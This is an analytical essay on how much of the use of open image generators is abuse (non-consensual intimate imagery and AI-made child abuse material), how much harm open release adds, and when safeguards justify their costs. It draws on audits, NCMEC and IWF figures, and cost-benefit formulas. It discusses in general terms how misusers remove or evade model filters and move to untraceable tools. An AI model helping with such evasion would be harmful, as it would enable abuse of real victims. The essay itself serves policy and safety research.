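The same card describes a "thinking" mode trained to turn prohibited requests into safe pictures. Before filtering, this mode produced violating images in 6.7% of attempts, compared with 22.0% in standard mode. If the model also changes harmless requests that look suspicious, counting refusals will miss that error because the user still receives a picture.

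The missing number, the share of harmless requests a filter blocks, strongly affects how many of its blocks are correct. Suppose a filter catches 96% of prohibited requests and 1% of all requests are prohibited. If it also blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, about 91% of its blocks are correct, but if it blocks 5% of them, only about 16% are correct.

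## How large is the malicious share of use?

People who defend open release often assume that nearly all users are benign. The best-known version comes from Emad Mostaque of Stability AI. When critics objected in 2022 that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornography and deepfakes, he told TechCrunch that "a percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity" (quoted in Smith, 2023, *OpenAI’s actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque*).

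Mostaque didn't say how large the percentage was. He was also talking about people, while a filter deals with requests, and the two shares can be far apart. If a share u of users want prohibited pictures and each of them sends m times as many requests as an ordinary user, their share of all requests is

u·m / (u·m + 1 − u)

Most requests to a service can be malicious even when almost all of its users are benign. If 5% of users are malicious and each sends 20 times as many requests as a benign user, they account for 51% of the traffic.

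### The audit of Hugging Face

The most direct evidence about open models comes from "Spaces", free web pages on Hugging Face where anyone can try a model without installing it. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Spaces in *Unmoderated by Design*, written for AI Forensics, a European nonprofit that wants Hugging Face to moderate them better.

To look for safety filters, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories on 25 June 2026, up to 100 in each, and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking outputs, mostly with the old Stable Diffusion filter, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. This method can miss protection outside a Space's own code, such as a filter run by an outside service or a safeguard in the model's weights.

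Bouchaud and Semenzin therefore tested the models too. They took the models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant, gave each one an AI-generated picture of a person, and asked in plain words for a topless version. Seven of the nine models complied. Each model got only one picture and one request, so the test shows that these seven can undress someone on request, but not how reliably they do it. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026).

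A tool's abilities are weak evidence of how people use it. In *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026) tested 155 phone apps that put one person's face on another's body and found that 70% had no technical safeguard against nude images. None was marketed as a tool for undressing people, and many users may only want funny pictures of their friends.

Bouchaud and Semenzin set up decoy image-editing Spaces to find out what people ask for. The decoys logged each request and returned an error message instead of an image. Nothing in their branding suggested sexual content. In one week they received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, sorted the submissions by content.

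The last two columns below are calculated from the published percentages. The submissions involving a minor also belong to the sexual categories above them.

| Kind of submission | Share as published | Share of all submissions | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary editing, such as removing a background | the remainder | 27% | 292 |
| Sexual | 73% of all | 73% | 789 |
| Sexual, seeking to undress or sexualise a person shown | 83% of sexual | 61% | 655 |
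| Sexual, other | the remainder | 12% | 134 |
| Sexual, involving a minor | 6.7% of sexual | 4.9% | 53 |

Of the people whom users sought to sexualise, 95% were women. Recognisable public figures appeared in only 3.6% of requests.

### How much weight can the 61% bear?

The figure is for submissions. The number of people who sent them is unknown because the researchers recorded no accounts or internet addresses, to protect users' privacy. They removed duplicates, but someone who got the error message and tried again in different words would count twice. If people seeking sexualised pictures sent, on average, three times as many distinct submissions as other users, they made up about 34% of users. If they sent ten times as many, they made up about 13%.

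The classifier adds some uncertainty. Bouchaud and Semenzin checked a subset of its answers by hand but published no error rate. Suppose it correctly labels a share s of the submissions that belong to a category and wrongly adds a share f of those that don't. If it puts a share q of all submissions in the category, the true share is

(q − f) / (s − f)

Even if the classifier wrongly flags a rather poor 20% of harmless cases while catching 95% of malicious ones, an observed malicious share of 61% implies a true share of about 54%, which is still a majority.

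The figure for minors is much more sensitive to classifier error. If the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of sexual requests involving only adults and caught 90% of those involving a minor, the true share would be about 2% of sexual requests instead of 6.7%. Age is hard to judge from a photograph, although at least one submission stated a child's age.

Not every request to sexualise a person shown is an attempt to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Some of the people pictured may have been AI-generated, and a few users may have uploaded pictures of themselves or of a consenting partner. Bouchaud and Semenzin say it is unclear how many of the people were real, but they think it highly likely that users were trying to make non-consensual images of real people. That is plausible for many of the submissions, but the logs contain no information about consent. The other 12% of submissions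 were sexual without seeking to sexualise anyone in the picture, and some of those may have been lawful adult material.

Who chooses which tool affects the malicious share more than any of this. People whom Gemini and ChatGPT have refused have to look elsewhere, and a free tool without filters is an obvious place to go, while someone who wants to remove a background can use almost any image editor. Suppose people send a million editing requests across all services, and 1% of them, 10,000, seek to sexualise a person. If all 10,000 go to permissive tools, along with 6,400 of the 990,000 ordinary requests, then 61% of the requests to those tools will seek to sexualise a person.

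Bouchaud and Semenzin call their 73% a lower bound on the share of requests that are sexual, because they did not market their tools as explicit. That is reasonable for tools that are marketed as explicit, but 73% is probably much too high for image editors in general.

The result still matters for Hugging Face, because a platform has to deal with the requests its tools receive, whatever drew the users there. Even if the classifier was wrong about a third of the 655 submissions, more than 400 attempts to sexualise someone would have reached a few unadvertised decoys in a week.

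### The response

Two days after the audit appeared, US Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, that the code review had covered nearly 500 Spaces (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). The 3% that checked outputs were therefore about 15 tools.

According to the letter, Hugging Face reportedly told the magazine WIRED that there was a "gap" in the use of safeguards by some developers of image-editing tools and that it was working on the problem. The company also said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked what limitations prevented this and whether the company had tried. She also asked how many tools it had found that could make NCII and how many it had removed, and set a deadline of 20 August.

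*Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the French media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the official French service for reporting illegal online content.

A 5 August update to the web page for AI Forensics' audit, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Hugging Face Space can produce non-consensual intimate imagery. AI Forensics had run it and found Spaces that could. Hugging Face has called it impossible to check every request, but the prototype checks each Space instead. It would identify the Spaces that most need a filter, though it would not measure how people use them.

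### Models made to depict real people

Before the decoys, researchers had to infer misuse from what people shared. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt counted model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai, calling a variant a deepfake model if its maker intended it to depict an identifiable person.

Researchers found 34,439 model variants tagged "celebrity" on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

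A small group made much of this supply. The variants came from 2,804 accounts, one of which had uploaded 975 of them. Nearly half the accounts had uploaded only one each, and these made up about 4% of the total. The number of variants is therefore a poor guide to how many people make them, just as the number of submissions is for the decoys.

Hawkins and colleagues then labelled 15,349 variants of two open model families by hand, after leaving out those with few downloads. The table gives deepfake models as a share of the variants they examined and of those variants' downloads. Downloads are monthly for Hugging Face and lifetime totals for Civitai.

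| Model family and platform | Share of variants | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face | 0.28% | 0.05% |
| Stable Diffusion on Civitai | 11% | 8.5% |
| Flux on Hugging Face | 14.5% | 3.3% |
| Flux on Civitai | 35% | 21% |

For Stable Diffusion, the share of variants was about 40 times as high on Civitai as on Hugging Face. The original models were the same, so the difference must come from the platforms and the people they attract. Flux, a newer family from Black Forest Labs, had a higher share than Stable Diffusion on both sites. Of the Flux add-on files uploaded to Civitai in December 2024, 44.3% depicted identifiable people.

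The shares can also change even if people want the same things. In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, the new policy would remove all of the roughly 35,000 deepfake models in the study. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues had put the total number of text-to-image models on Hugging Face at just over 50,000, so the site's low percentages for deepfakes were soon out of date.

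A deepfake model is not necessarily a tool for NCII, since it can also draw the person fully clothed. Only 16% of the Stable Diffusion deepfake models and 10% of the Flux ones were also classified as sexual based on their names, usually because they depicted performers in adult films. These percentages probably understate the share made for sexual purposes. Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people even before the ban, so makers had a reason to choose discreet names, and 14.5% of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy". Hawkins and colleagues found no sign that any of the people depicted had agreed to it.

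A sexual model need not depict a real person. Among variants with sexual names, about 69% of those for Stable Diffusion and about 38% of those for Flux were not made to depict anyone identifiable. Their pictures may show invented adults and harm nobody, although a user can still combine such a model with someone's photograph.

### Explicit use as a stand-in for abuse

Explicit pictures are much easier to count than abusive ones. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) covers more than 40 million images posted to Civitai. The share that the platform rated "not safe for work" rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

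The 80% figure is not a rate of abuse, because the rating depends on what a picture shows, not on whether anyone consented. A drawing of an imaginary couple counts the same as a fake nude of a classmate. Selection also affects the figure, since many image services refuse adult content and people who want to make it lawfully also gather where it is allowed. The figure covers only what users chose to post.

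In their study of open video generators, Kamachee and colleagues assume that explicit use of a model is an informative sign of its use for NCII. They divide each model's share of explicit search results by its share of ordinary ones, so a ratio above 1 means that the model is more prominent in explicit material. The assumption is reasonable for identifying the models abusers are likely to choose, because a model that draws nudity well can do so whether or not the person depicted has consented. But it can't be used to estimate the proportion of users who abuse a model, because some explicit use is consensual, as Kamachee and colleagues recognise.

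Their ratios also depend heavily on where they looked, so the same model can appear almost free of explicit use or dominated by it. For LTX-Video, one of the ten model families, the ratio was 0.04 on Reddit forums, 2.33 among models on Civitai and an archive of its models, and 0.17 among finished videos on Civitai.

Kamachee and colleagues also looked up Grok Imagine, a hosted video generator whose operator, xAI, deliberately allows explicit content. Its ratio on Reddit in November 2025 was 0.58, compared with 1.39 for the open model family Wan. A few weeks later, Grok became the best-known case of mass misuse.

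### Grok, a hosted model

The surge began when users of X asked Grok to undress women in photographs posted there. Researcher Genevieve Oh, whose analysis Kamachee and colleagues cite, counted a peak of 7,751 sexualised images in a single hour on 8 January 2026. Daffalla and colleagues estimate a lower peak of 6,700 an hour, before the function went behind a paywall. Both numbers are alarming, but the share can't be calculated from either without the total number of images. The 7,751 images could have been 3% of about 258,000 or 61% of about 12,700.

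*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (2026) covers about 50,000 conversations on X in which Grok generated images. Roughly 1,500 of them, or 3%, resulted in a non-consensual intimate image. These conversations occurred throughout the period studied, not just during a brief craze.

Many of the requests did not ask for nudity, so a filter that detects only nudity would miss some of them. Users asked for more revealing pictures in 60.4% of cases, a sexualised outfit in 54.1%, and less clothing or more nudity in 42.2%. Some requests fell into several categories. The target was a single person in 85.9% of the conversations.

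The 3% and 61% figures were measured too differently to show that hosted models attract less abuse than open ones. For Grok, the researchers counted only conversations that ended in a prohibited picture, which leaves out refused requests, while the decoys logged every request and fulfilled none. People came across Grok while using X for other purposes and made these requests in public, whereas visitors to the decoys had gone looking for an image editor. The Spaces on Hugging Face are also hosted, even though many of the models behind them are open.

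These counts miss people who run a model on their own computers, unless they share something. The published figures don't show whether abusers are more common in this group than among other users. They may be more common because a private copy leaves no record with an operator, or less common because installing the software takes effort and also appeals to artists and researchers.

No single percentage describes all users of open models, because the share of malicious use depends on the tool, where people find it, and what its filters and its competitors' filters block. A low share on a strict service may only mean that the people it refused went elsewhere. For the strict filter in the earlier base-rate example, about 60% of blocks would be correct if the malicious share were 3%, and about 99% if it were 61%. An operator who uses another service's malicious share could therefore badly misjudge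 how many innocent users the filter blocks.

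## How much harm does an open release add to what would happen anyway?

Openly released image generators have increased the supply of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), but nobody has measured by how much. People made both with other tools before 2022, and some who now use open models would otherwise have used something else. Researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the harm that a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow.

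Suppose people make V abusive images with a new model, and a share s of those images would have existed anyway because their makers would have used another tool. The release then added

V × (1 − s)

If V is 10,000 images and s is 80%, the release adds 2,000 images. Investigators can estimate V, at least roughly, by counting, but nobody can observe s, because it depends on what people would have done if the model had never been released.

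### Six steps for assessing a release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk. (Foundation models are large general-purpose models that others can adapt.) The table shows how the paper applies the six steps to digitally altered NCII.

| Step | Question | Answer for NCII |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures and of people they know |
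| Existing risk | How much of this happens without open models? | People used Photoshop and later face-swapping programs; by 2020, one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Social media platforms can curb the spread of images, and a nonprofit coordinates removals across sites |
| Evidence of added risk | What does the open model make easier? | Someone can tailor a model to a particular person, non-experts can then use it, and users can get around its filters |
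| Ease of defence | Can new defences keep up? | Stopping the spread of general models is not feasible, but acting against models made for abuse is |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What might change the answer? | Existing models will stay in use, and offenders can move to small or encrypted platforms |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and that defending against it looks hard. They reach the opposite conclusion about programs that search software for security flaws, because attackers already had such programs and defenders can use the same models to find and repair the flaws first. A woman whose classmate makes a fake nude of her can't use an image generator to protect herself in a similar way.

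Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to score seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and only the one on CSAM covered every step fully. That 2023 study found that photorealistic computer-made images were less than 1% of the CSAM on the forums it examined, and that most of those images came from versions of Stable Diffusion.

Kapoor and colleagues scored a study of non-consensual intimate imagery by the analysis company Graphika, which linked the growth of services that make such images to open models. But Graphika did not compare those models with hosted ones or with Photoshop, or examine existing defences. The judgement that the added risk is "considerable" therefore rests on documented incidents and on an argument about what the technology makes easier. Kapoor and colleagues call their own analysis preliminary.

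The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, adopted the same definition of marginal risk. NTIA's *Societal Risks and Well-Being* concludes that open models increase the risk of CSAM and NCII compared with both hosted models and older technology, mainly because offenders can make enough material to overwhelm platforms' moderators and the police. NTIA is less sure that open models add much to the risk of political deepfakes, which people can already make with hosted models.

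NTIA gives no estimate of the increase and warns that precise ones are hard to produce. It says open models generate most of this material, but acknowledges that the fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024 came from a hosted model. NTIA's agreement with Kapoor and colleagues is also weaker support than it seems, because NTIA uses their framework and much of the same research.

### The two releases of 2022

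The closest thing to a test of marginal risk came in 2022, when the hosted DALL-E 2 and the open Stable Diffusion appeared within five months of each other. In an essay written that autumn, Casper, Christoffersen and Yew list ten safeguards on DALL-E 2, including a waiting list, a requirement that users explain why they wanted access, and a prompt filter that blocked famous people's names. They knew of no clear case of anyone making particularly offensive pictures with it. On Reddit they found users who had tried and failed to make pornography, often getting banned.

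Stability AI released Stable Diffusion to the public on 22 August, 12 days after announcing a release for researchers. The company had tried to limit access to people who registered and gave a reason, but the weights leaked online a few days before the public release. By the time of the essay, people were using the model to make realistic pornography, and Reddit had closed several forums for AI-made pornography under its rules against non-consensual intimate media.

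Kamachee and colleagues report that people at first misused the model mostly to make pictures of celebrities. Personalisation methods then extended the abuse to anyone with a few photographs online. The paper cites Graphika's finding that 34 providers of synthetic NCII drew over 24 million unique visitors in September 2023. ActiveFence estimated that discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals rose by 400% between 2022 and 2023. Both figures measure interest in the images rather than how many were made.

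The timing suggests that open release caused much of this growth, but there are other possible causes. Tools for making fake nudes had become more common since 2017, and their use might have kept growing anyway. Kamachee and colleagues argue that the older tools demanded skill or gave unconvincing results. That is true of Photoshop, but the Telegram bot already let unskilled people make fake nudes, though it was not very flexible and the images were not very realistic. Part of the contrast may also come from OpenAI's stricter screening of its training data.

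Add-on techniques such as personalisation are better seen as part of what the release made possible than as a separate cause of harm, because people could apply them freely only to a model whose weights they had.

Falling costs are a stronger rival explanation. If Stability AI had held back, another developer might soon have released something similar. Casper and colleagues accept that such generators were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". If an equally dangerous model would have appeared T months later, and people make h abusive images a month with the first one, the release added roughly

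h × T

If an open release comes six months before a similar model would have appeared anyway, and people use it to make 1,000 harmful images a month, the release adds 6,000 images, regardless of how many people make in later years. The figure could be higher if the early release created a lasting community of people who improve the tools.

The two releases also affected each other. Once Stable Diffusion was available, anyone wanting abusive pictures had little reason to try to get around DALL-E 2's filters, so DALL-E 2's good record after August is partly due to the availability of an easier tool. Before August, OpenAI's waiting list kept the number of users down. Casper and colleagues argue that OpenAI helped bring about Stable Diffusion by showing that the technology worked and publishing many of the details.

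DALL-E 2's record is still good evidence that an operator who tries hard can keep this kind of abuse rare on its own service, but it doesn't show how many of the images made with Stable Diffusion would have existed without that model.

### What do the harm figures count?

The most quoted American figures come from the CyberTipline, the reporting service of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports involving generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. A report can concern an image, a chat, a failed attempt to make an image, or old abuse photographs in a company's training data.

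| Subject of the 2025 reports | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| CSAM that other companies found in training data | over 12,000 |
| Users altering or engaging with a CSAM file through AI, without a text prompt | over 145,000 |
| Users uploading a file and writing prompts to try to make CSAM | over 30,000 |
| Users making or possessing AI-made CSAM | over 7,000 |
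| Other exploitation, such as through chat | over 3,000 |
| Role of AI unclear | over 133,000 |

The rows below Amazon's add up to about 330,000, but there should be roughly 400,000 reports excluding Amazon's. EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025* (2026) puts the number of reports in which AI's role was unclear at more than 200,000, which would account for the difference.

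Amazon's reports concerned matches with known abuse images in its training data, not AI-made images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the company scanned the data for these matches and ticked a box labelled "Generative AI" on the reporting form. It had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, so many of the matches were probably not CSAM. According to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), Amazon removed the material before training its models.

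The earlier rise to 67,000 may have a similar flaw. Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If Amazon ticked the same box on all of them, its reports made up 46% of that year's total.

These reports are a particularly poor measure of the abuse of open models, because most of them come from companies that can see what their users do. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI alone filed 75,000 of the roughly 105,000 AI-related reports that did not come from Amazon. When someone runs a model at home, the images go unreported unless they turn up elsewhere. The total can therefore rise because hosted services have become better at detecting abuse.

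NCMEC's count of files is more useful. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labelled only about 11,000. According to NCMEC's *The work never stops*, the CyberTipline received more than 61.8 million files in 2025 alone, so the AI-made share was well under 1%. NCMEC also reports more than 275 identified direct victims of AI-made CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of those cases, the offender was someone in the child's life.

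The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, reported an even more striking rise in January 2026. The number of AI-made abuse videos it discovered had grown by 26,362% in a year, from 13 in 2024, which implies 3,440 in 2025. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) later gave 3,443, an increase of 26,385%.

More than 3,400 videos is a serious number, and IWF placed 65% of them in the most severe legal category. But the percentage increase is so large mainly because there were almost no such videos the year before. Other IWF measures for the same two years show very different growth rates.

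| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-made videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Reports containing realistic AI-made CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| AI-made images and videos together | about 7,040 (calculated) | 8,029 | +14% |
| AI-made still images | about 7,030 (calculated) | 4,586 | −35% (calculated) |

The second row comes from IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026), and the 14% comes from Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026). The calculated figures are valid only if IWF used the same definitions in both years. If it did, the number of still images it found fell by about a third while the number of videos rose sharply.

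The fall did not last. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF found 6,310 AI-made images in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 12,600.

All these numbers cover only what IWF found. IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts AI-made pictures at about 1% of the 449,298 criminal images it recorded in 2025. According to Euronews, analysts label an item as AI-made if it contains obvious mistakes, the victim says it is AI-made, or the creator has given information about how it was made. A convincing fake may therefore pass for a photograph, and more will as the models improve. IWF also can't see what people keep on their own devices or share over encrypted networks.

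IWF's observations of offenders are better evidence about open release than its totals are. Its analysts report that open models remain the "tool of choice" for making AI-generated CSAM. Members of some dark-web forums warn one another against hosted models such as Grok Imagine because the operator could trace them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one for this purpose. For these offenders, even a hosted model with weak filters is a poor substitute for a private copy. However, they are probably more careful than most, so their habits are weak evidence about a teenager who visits a "nudify" website.

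### Harms that do not show up in the counts

A count of images gives equal weight to pictures of invented children and pictures of abuse survivors. IWF describes a woman, now in her twenties, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. Offenders have since trained add-on models on those images and shared them for free, so new pictures of her abuse can appear indefinitely. Even when no real child is recognisable, moderators and police have to sort through synthetic images to find children who need rescuing. Kapoor and colleagues add that people who possess real abuse material can claim that it is AI-made.

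Most research on how such images affect victims concerns photographs. In a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, cited by IWF, nearly 70% of survivors said they constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them, and 30% said this had already happened. People shown in realistic fakes could plausibly have the same fear, because a stranger who recognises the face can't tell that the scene is invented. But the survey predates modern image generators, so it can't show whether the effects of fakes are equally severe.

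Adults can also suffer badly from a fake. Casper and colleagues describe a journalist who received death threats after a fake sex video of her spread online. She could not eat, and she stopped writing for months. This happened before 2022, which suggests that fakes could already cause this much suffering before open image generators were released. The generators made it possible to inflict it on many more people with less effort. IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* reports that hundreds of British under-18s sought help over sexual images of themselves that they said were faked or manipulated.

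Some of the harm is worry among people who never become targets. In a 2026 survey by the UK Safer Internet Centre, 60% of young people said they worried about someone using AI to make inappropriate images of them.

IWF also argues that AI-made CSAM makes viewers more likely to abuse children in person. It cites a survey of CSAM users in which 37% said they had sought contact with a child after viewing such material. The survey covered CSAM of all kinds. It also does not show that viewing caused the behaviour, because people who already wanted contact may be more likely to view CSAM. IWF says there is no evidence that synthetic images keep offenders away from real children.

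### Is it too late to protect new models?

Nobody can recall the unsafe models already in circulation. One common argument is that safeguards on new models burden honest users without preventing any abuse, because anyone who wants abusive images will use an old model. This assumes that s in the earlier formula is close to 100% for every new release.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. It is most convincing when a new model is only slightly better than an unsafe one people already have, and much weaker when the new model can do something the old ones can't. Stable Diffusion had been available for over two years by the end of 2024, yet the IWF found only 13 AI-made abuse videos that year. The thousands that followed in 2025 needed better video generators. So a developer deciding in 2024 whether to protect an open video model could not fairly have said it was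 too late.

Kamachee and colleagues also reply that safeguards can work by requiring extra time, effort or skill, even if determined people get through. These obstacles should matter most to people who act on impulse or lack technical skill, including many teenagers. In South Korea, where fake sexual images spread through more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions in 2024, teenagers made up more than 80% of those arrested, according to IWF. Their share of all offenders is probably lower, since a pupil who targets classmates is easier to identify than a stranger on an encrypted network. Still, the arrests show that young offenders are a large group.

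Early decisions can also shape what later users expect. Kamachee and colleagues argue that a careless release attracts communities devoted to getting around safeguards, while safe practices at large companies keep abusive uses marginal. They offer little direct evidence, but their claim fits the growth of forums and add-on tools after August 2022.

### How far does the comparison with piracy carry?

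The main evidence that making misuse less convenient reduces it comes from pirated films and music. Kamachee and colleagues cite a Hudson Institute article reporting that legal sales rose by 11% to 14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies. Other research they cite found that people turned to legal sources when search engines ranked piracy sites lower. The pirated files were still online, but fewer people went to the trouble of finding them.

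Open models, like pirated films, are files that anyone can copy and that most people find through a small number of large websites. But someone who can't find a pirated film can buy the same film legally, whereas nobody can legally buy a fake nude of a classmate, so a frustrated user may give up or search harder. The increase in sales also doesn't show how much piracy fell.

A film pirate also has to search again for every new film, while someone who has downloaded an unfiltered model can use it indefinitely. Friction therefore stops people mainly before their first download. It has a more lasting effect on those who rely on websites and apps, because a platform or payment company can cut off access at any time.

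The piracy research also tested a different measure, in which search engines made existing illegal copies harder to find. That resembles a platform removing abusive models more than a developer adding safeguards to a new one. Those safeguards leave older models available, and users can keep using them, as many did when Stable Diffusion 2.0 came out. Safeguards on new models should matter more as the old ones become outdated, provided that other developers adopt them too.

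Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people is a closer comparison. Users re-uploaded only about one in seven of the banned models to Hugging Face, but some of the rest survive in an archive that other users built to evade Civitai's rules, and the most popular models may have been the most likely to reappear. Kamachee and colleagues report that Hugging Face left some of the re-uploaded models available for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Nobody has published data on whether people made fewer abusive images after the ban.

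The benefit of friction also depends on whether one counts offenders, images or victims. Suppose casual users are 90% of offenders but make only 10% of the images, and friction deters half of them. The number of offenders then falls by 45%, but the number of images falls by only 5%. If most casual offenders target someone whom nobody else targets, such as a classmate, the number of victims could fall far more than the number of images, and a count like IWF's would barely reflect the improvement.

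### Compared with what?

An estimate of marginal risk depends on what the release is compared with. Kapoor and colleagues note that this baseline can be the world as it is or a hypothetical alternative, such as offering the same model only through a server. They warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe. An open release adds a great deal of risk compared with a service as strict as DALL-E 2 was in 2022, but much less compared with Grok at the height of the abuse in January 2026.

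Developers will often find it natural to compare a new model with the most dangerous one already available. That is the right comparison for predicting what one release will change, but it can hide a large increase over time. Suppose that people make 1,000 abusive images a month before any open generator exists. Ten developers then release models in turn, and each release raises the current level by 10%. After the tenth, the level is

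1,000 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2,594

If ten developers release models one after another, and each model adds 10% to the abuse already happening, together they more than double it. Each developer can still truthfully say that its own model added only a tenth. A rule that permits any release with a marginal risk of 10% or less would allow all ten.

Simultaneous releases cause a similar problem. If two companies release equally capable and equally unsafe models in the same week, offenders who lost access to one could switch to the other. The marginal risk of each release is then close to zero, even though the abuse of both models would not have happened if both companies had held back.

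Comparing every release with the world before 2022 would avoid these results, but it would mean blaming the newest developer for harm that earlier ones caused and that nobody can now undo. A lawmaker or platform setting a rule for everyone can instead compare the outcome if all developers added a safeguard with the outcome if none did. In the example of ten developers, a safeguard that halved what each release added would bring the final level to about 1,629 images a month instead of 2,594.

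A single developer can make a narrower comparison, between the model it plans to release and the same model with stronger safeguards. The difference in harm between the two is the harm the developer can still prevent without cancelling the release. Other companies' models matter here only because offenders may switch to them. Even an accurate estimate of the difference would not settle whether to release the model, because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, their six steps do not weigh the added risk against the benefits.

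## When do the benefits of a release justify the misuse that remains?

If we simply weigh benefits against harms, a developer can justify a release when the benefit to honest users exceeds the harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. When misuse has a real victim, this weighing usually favours adding a safeguard, even one that many people can remove. Whether it favours the release itself depends on quantities nobody has measured. Some people reject weighing benefits against harms altogether, at least for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI in Europe, the US, China and the UK, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when or how developers should release advanced models openly.

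### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Nearly every attempt to stop harmful uses of AI also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and measure it with two ratios. The Value Ratio compares the total harm of misuse with the total benefit of legitimate use:

(number of misuses / number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse / average benefit of a use)

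If the ratio is above 1, misuse does more harm than legitimate use does good. The Targetedness Ratio compares a safeguard's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use:

(share of misuses caught / share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on a caught misuse / average effect on a caught use)

(The paper's prose inverts this fraction, but the version here matches its printed formula and its view that a higher ratio is better.) The second factor is what happens after a request is blocked. An artist may lose a minute rewording the request, while an abuser may lose only slightly more time switching to another model.

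Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm a safeguard prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a result above 1 favours the safeguard. Anderljung and Hazell want both the harm and the benefit to include effects on other people. Restricting a model can stop academics from examining it for flaws, which is a lost benefit to everyone. As an example of wider harm, they cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies did not invest in blocking it, which would make email less useful even to those who never fall for a scam.

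### A worked example

Suppose a model has N benign users, who each gain a benefit b, and m misusers, who each cause harm h. A safeguard stops a share s of the misusers but costs a share c of the benign users their benefit. It is worth having if

s·m·h > c·N·b

Here m·h/(N·b) is the Value Ratio and s/c is the Targetedness Ratio.

Suppose an image generator has a million benign users, who each gain a benefit b, and 10,000 misusers, who each do harm h. A safeguard that stops 60% of the misusers but also drives away 2% of the benign users prevents 6,000h of harm and loses 20,000b of benefit, so it is worthwhile if h is more than 3.3 times b. If misusers can easily remove the safeguard, so that it stops only 10% of them, h has to be more than 20 times b.

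The harm to the victim of a fake nude can easily exceed even 20b. If b is the value of one enjoyable evening, 20b is the value of less than three weeks of such evenings.

The figure of 20 also assumes that benign users keep a safeguard that misusers remove. But an artist running a private copy can switch off an annoying filter too. If c falls in the same proportion as s, from 2% to 0.33%, the bar drops back to 3.3, because the filter does less damage as well as less good. Filtered training data is different, because an artist who doesn't know how to retrain a model is left with all of its drawbacks.

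The same quantities can show whether to release the model at all. With the safeguard in place, the release does more good than harm if

(1 − c)·N·b > (1 − s)·m·h

where b and h include only the benefit and harm that the release adds to what people could already do.

| Safeguard | Misusers stopped | Benign users lost | Safeguard pays if h is above | Release pays if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
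| None | 0 | 0 | – | 100b |
| Hard to remove | 6,000 | 20,000 | 3.3b | 245b |
| Removed mainly by misusers | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20b | 109b |
| Removed by both groups | 1,000 | 3,333 | 3.3b | 111b |

If h is 150 times b, the release does more good than harm with a safeguard that is hard to remove, but more harm than good with no safeguard or with either kind that is easily removed. A developer therefore can't justify a release by pointing to a filter that it expects most misusers to switch off.

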